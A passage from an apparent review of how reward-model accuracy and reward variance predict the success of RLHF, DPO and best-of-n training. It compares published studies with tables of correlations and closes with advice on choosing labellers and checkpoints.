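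They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow even when training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. Because the variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, the reward that works best for training one model can work poorly for another.

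Their main experiment trained Pythia 2.8B with a policy gradient method called RLOO, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. They compared five trained rewards, three of which appear below, with the true reward and a version of it that preserves every ranking but compresses the gaps:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
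| Trained only on pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each kind of pair | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the data, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Policies trained on the compressed reward improved slowly, and for the first few passes some trained rewards worked better than the true one. With longer training, policies trained on imperfect rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

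The negative correlations are partly due to the compressed reward, which the researchers built to be accurate but uninformative. Among the five trained rewards, variance is almost perfectly positively correlated with accuracy on the policy's own responses, so comparing these five cannot show which of the two matters. The compressed reward, however, shows that variance has an effect of its own.

This effect does not occur in iterative DPO, which uses the labeller's scores only to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Compressing the scores would therefore produce the same training pairs. In the three-response example, the accurate teacher would give the pair A and C, the best and worst responses, while the less accurate one would give A and B. Razin, Wang and colleagues likewise prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

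The distinction also affects the choice between implicit and explicit rewards. Razin and colleagues mainly found that implicit rewards depend more on particular tokens, but they also found that explicit rewards separate responses more widely after normalisation. This wider separation should make reinforcement learning with explicit rewards faster, but it cannot explain the result of Lin and colleagues, because their labellers supplied only rankings.

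### A claimed optimum at moderate accuracy

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that moderately accurate reward models train better language models than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to answer factual questions. They trained separate reward models to score relevance, factuality and completeness, stopping at different points to get accuracies from 44% to 77%. For all three qualities, a reward model of intermediate accuracy produced the best language model. The researchers suggest that the most accurate reward models cause overfitting.

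The result is weaker than the title implies. If 20 rewards were equally good for training, the best policy would come from a reward other than the most accurate one in 95% of experiments. The judges were also reward models, with accuracies of 70 to 78%, about the same as the rewards that trained the best policies. In two of the three tasks, the most successful reward gave more varied scores than the most accurate one, so differences in reward variance may explain some of the pattern. These experiments give no reason to prefer a less accurate reward when everything else is equal.

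### Why the correlations differ so much

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts training results may depend on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy on multilingual prompts. Accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on CARE, a test of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how well a reward model worked for training.

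*R-Align* (2026) examined generative reward models, which write a rationale before giving a verdict. Their accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies. A stricter score, which also requires the rationale to be sound, correlated at 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such small differences are a poor basis for choosing between models.

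Malik and colleagues also tested eight strong reward models that they class as on-policy. Their scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies they trained with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. The table includes correlations calculated from their published results:

| Study | Use of the reward | Test pairs | Correlation of accuracy with the outcome |
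|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Labels for DPO | Chatbot Arena votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | RewardBench | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | RewardBench | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-n | RewardBench 2 | 0.35 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | RewardBench 2 | −0.22 |
| Razin, Wang and colleagues | RLOO | The policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Razin, Wang and colleagues | RLOO | UltraFeedback | −0.51 |

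The weak link is therefore not unique to DPO's implicit reward. In both studies that tried two methods, accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results, as expected if reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. The results also depend on how much the reward models differ in quality. Wen and colleagues created large differences by flipping labels, whereas Malik and colleagues compared models that were all fairly good.

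### Choosing a labeller or a checkpoint

For iterative DPO, a developer can reasonably choose the more accurate labeller if the test uses the current policy's responses to the prompts planned for training, with preferences from the people or model whose approval matters. A difference in accuracy of 3 percentage points takes roughly 2,000 pairs to distinguish from chance, or fewer if the labellers tend to make the same mistakes. Comparing the average length of the responses each labeller prefers is also useful, because a length bias can do more harm than the same number of random errors. A lead of a few points on a public leaderboard is weak evidence for choosing one labeller over another.

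For reinforcement learning, the developer should also check how much the normalised scores vary across the policy's own responses, and repeat the check for each new policy. If the reward will score partial responses, checking its accuracy on complete ones is not enough.

Accuracy is less helpful for choosing a checkpoint. A DPO checkpoint whose implicit reward ranks the policy's current responses well may be a good labeller for the next round, but another checkpoint may write better text. The labeller's accuracy also cannot show when to stop adding rounds, since the second round in Lin and colleagues' experiment added only 0.3 points with the explicit labeller and 0.1 with the implicit one. Comparing the new policy's responses with the previous round's would show directly whether the latest round helped.
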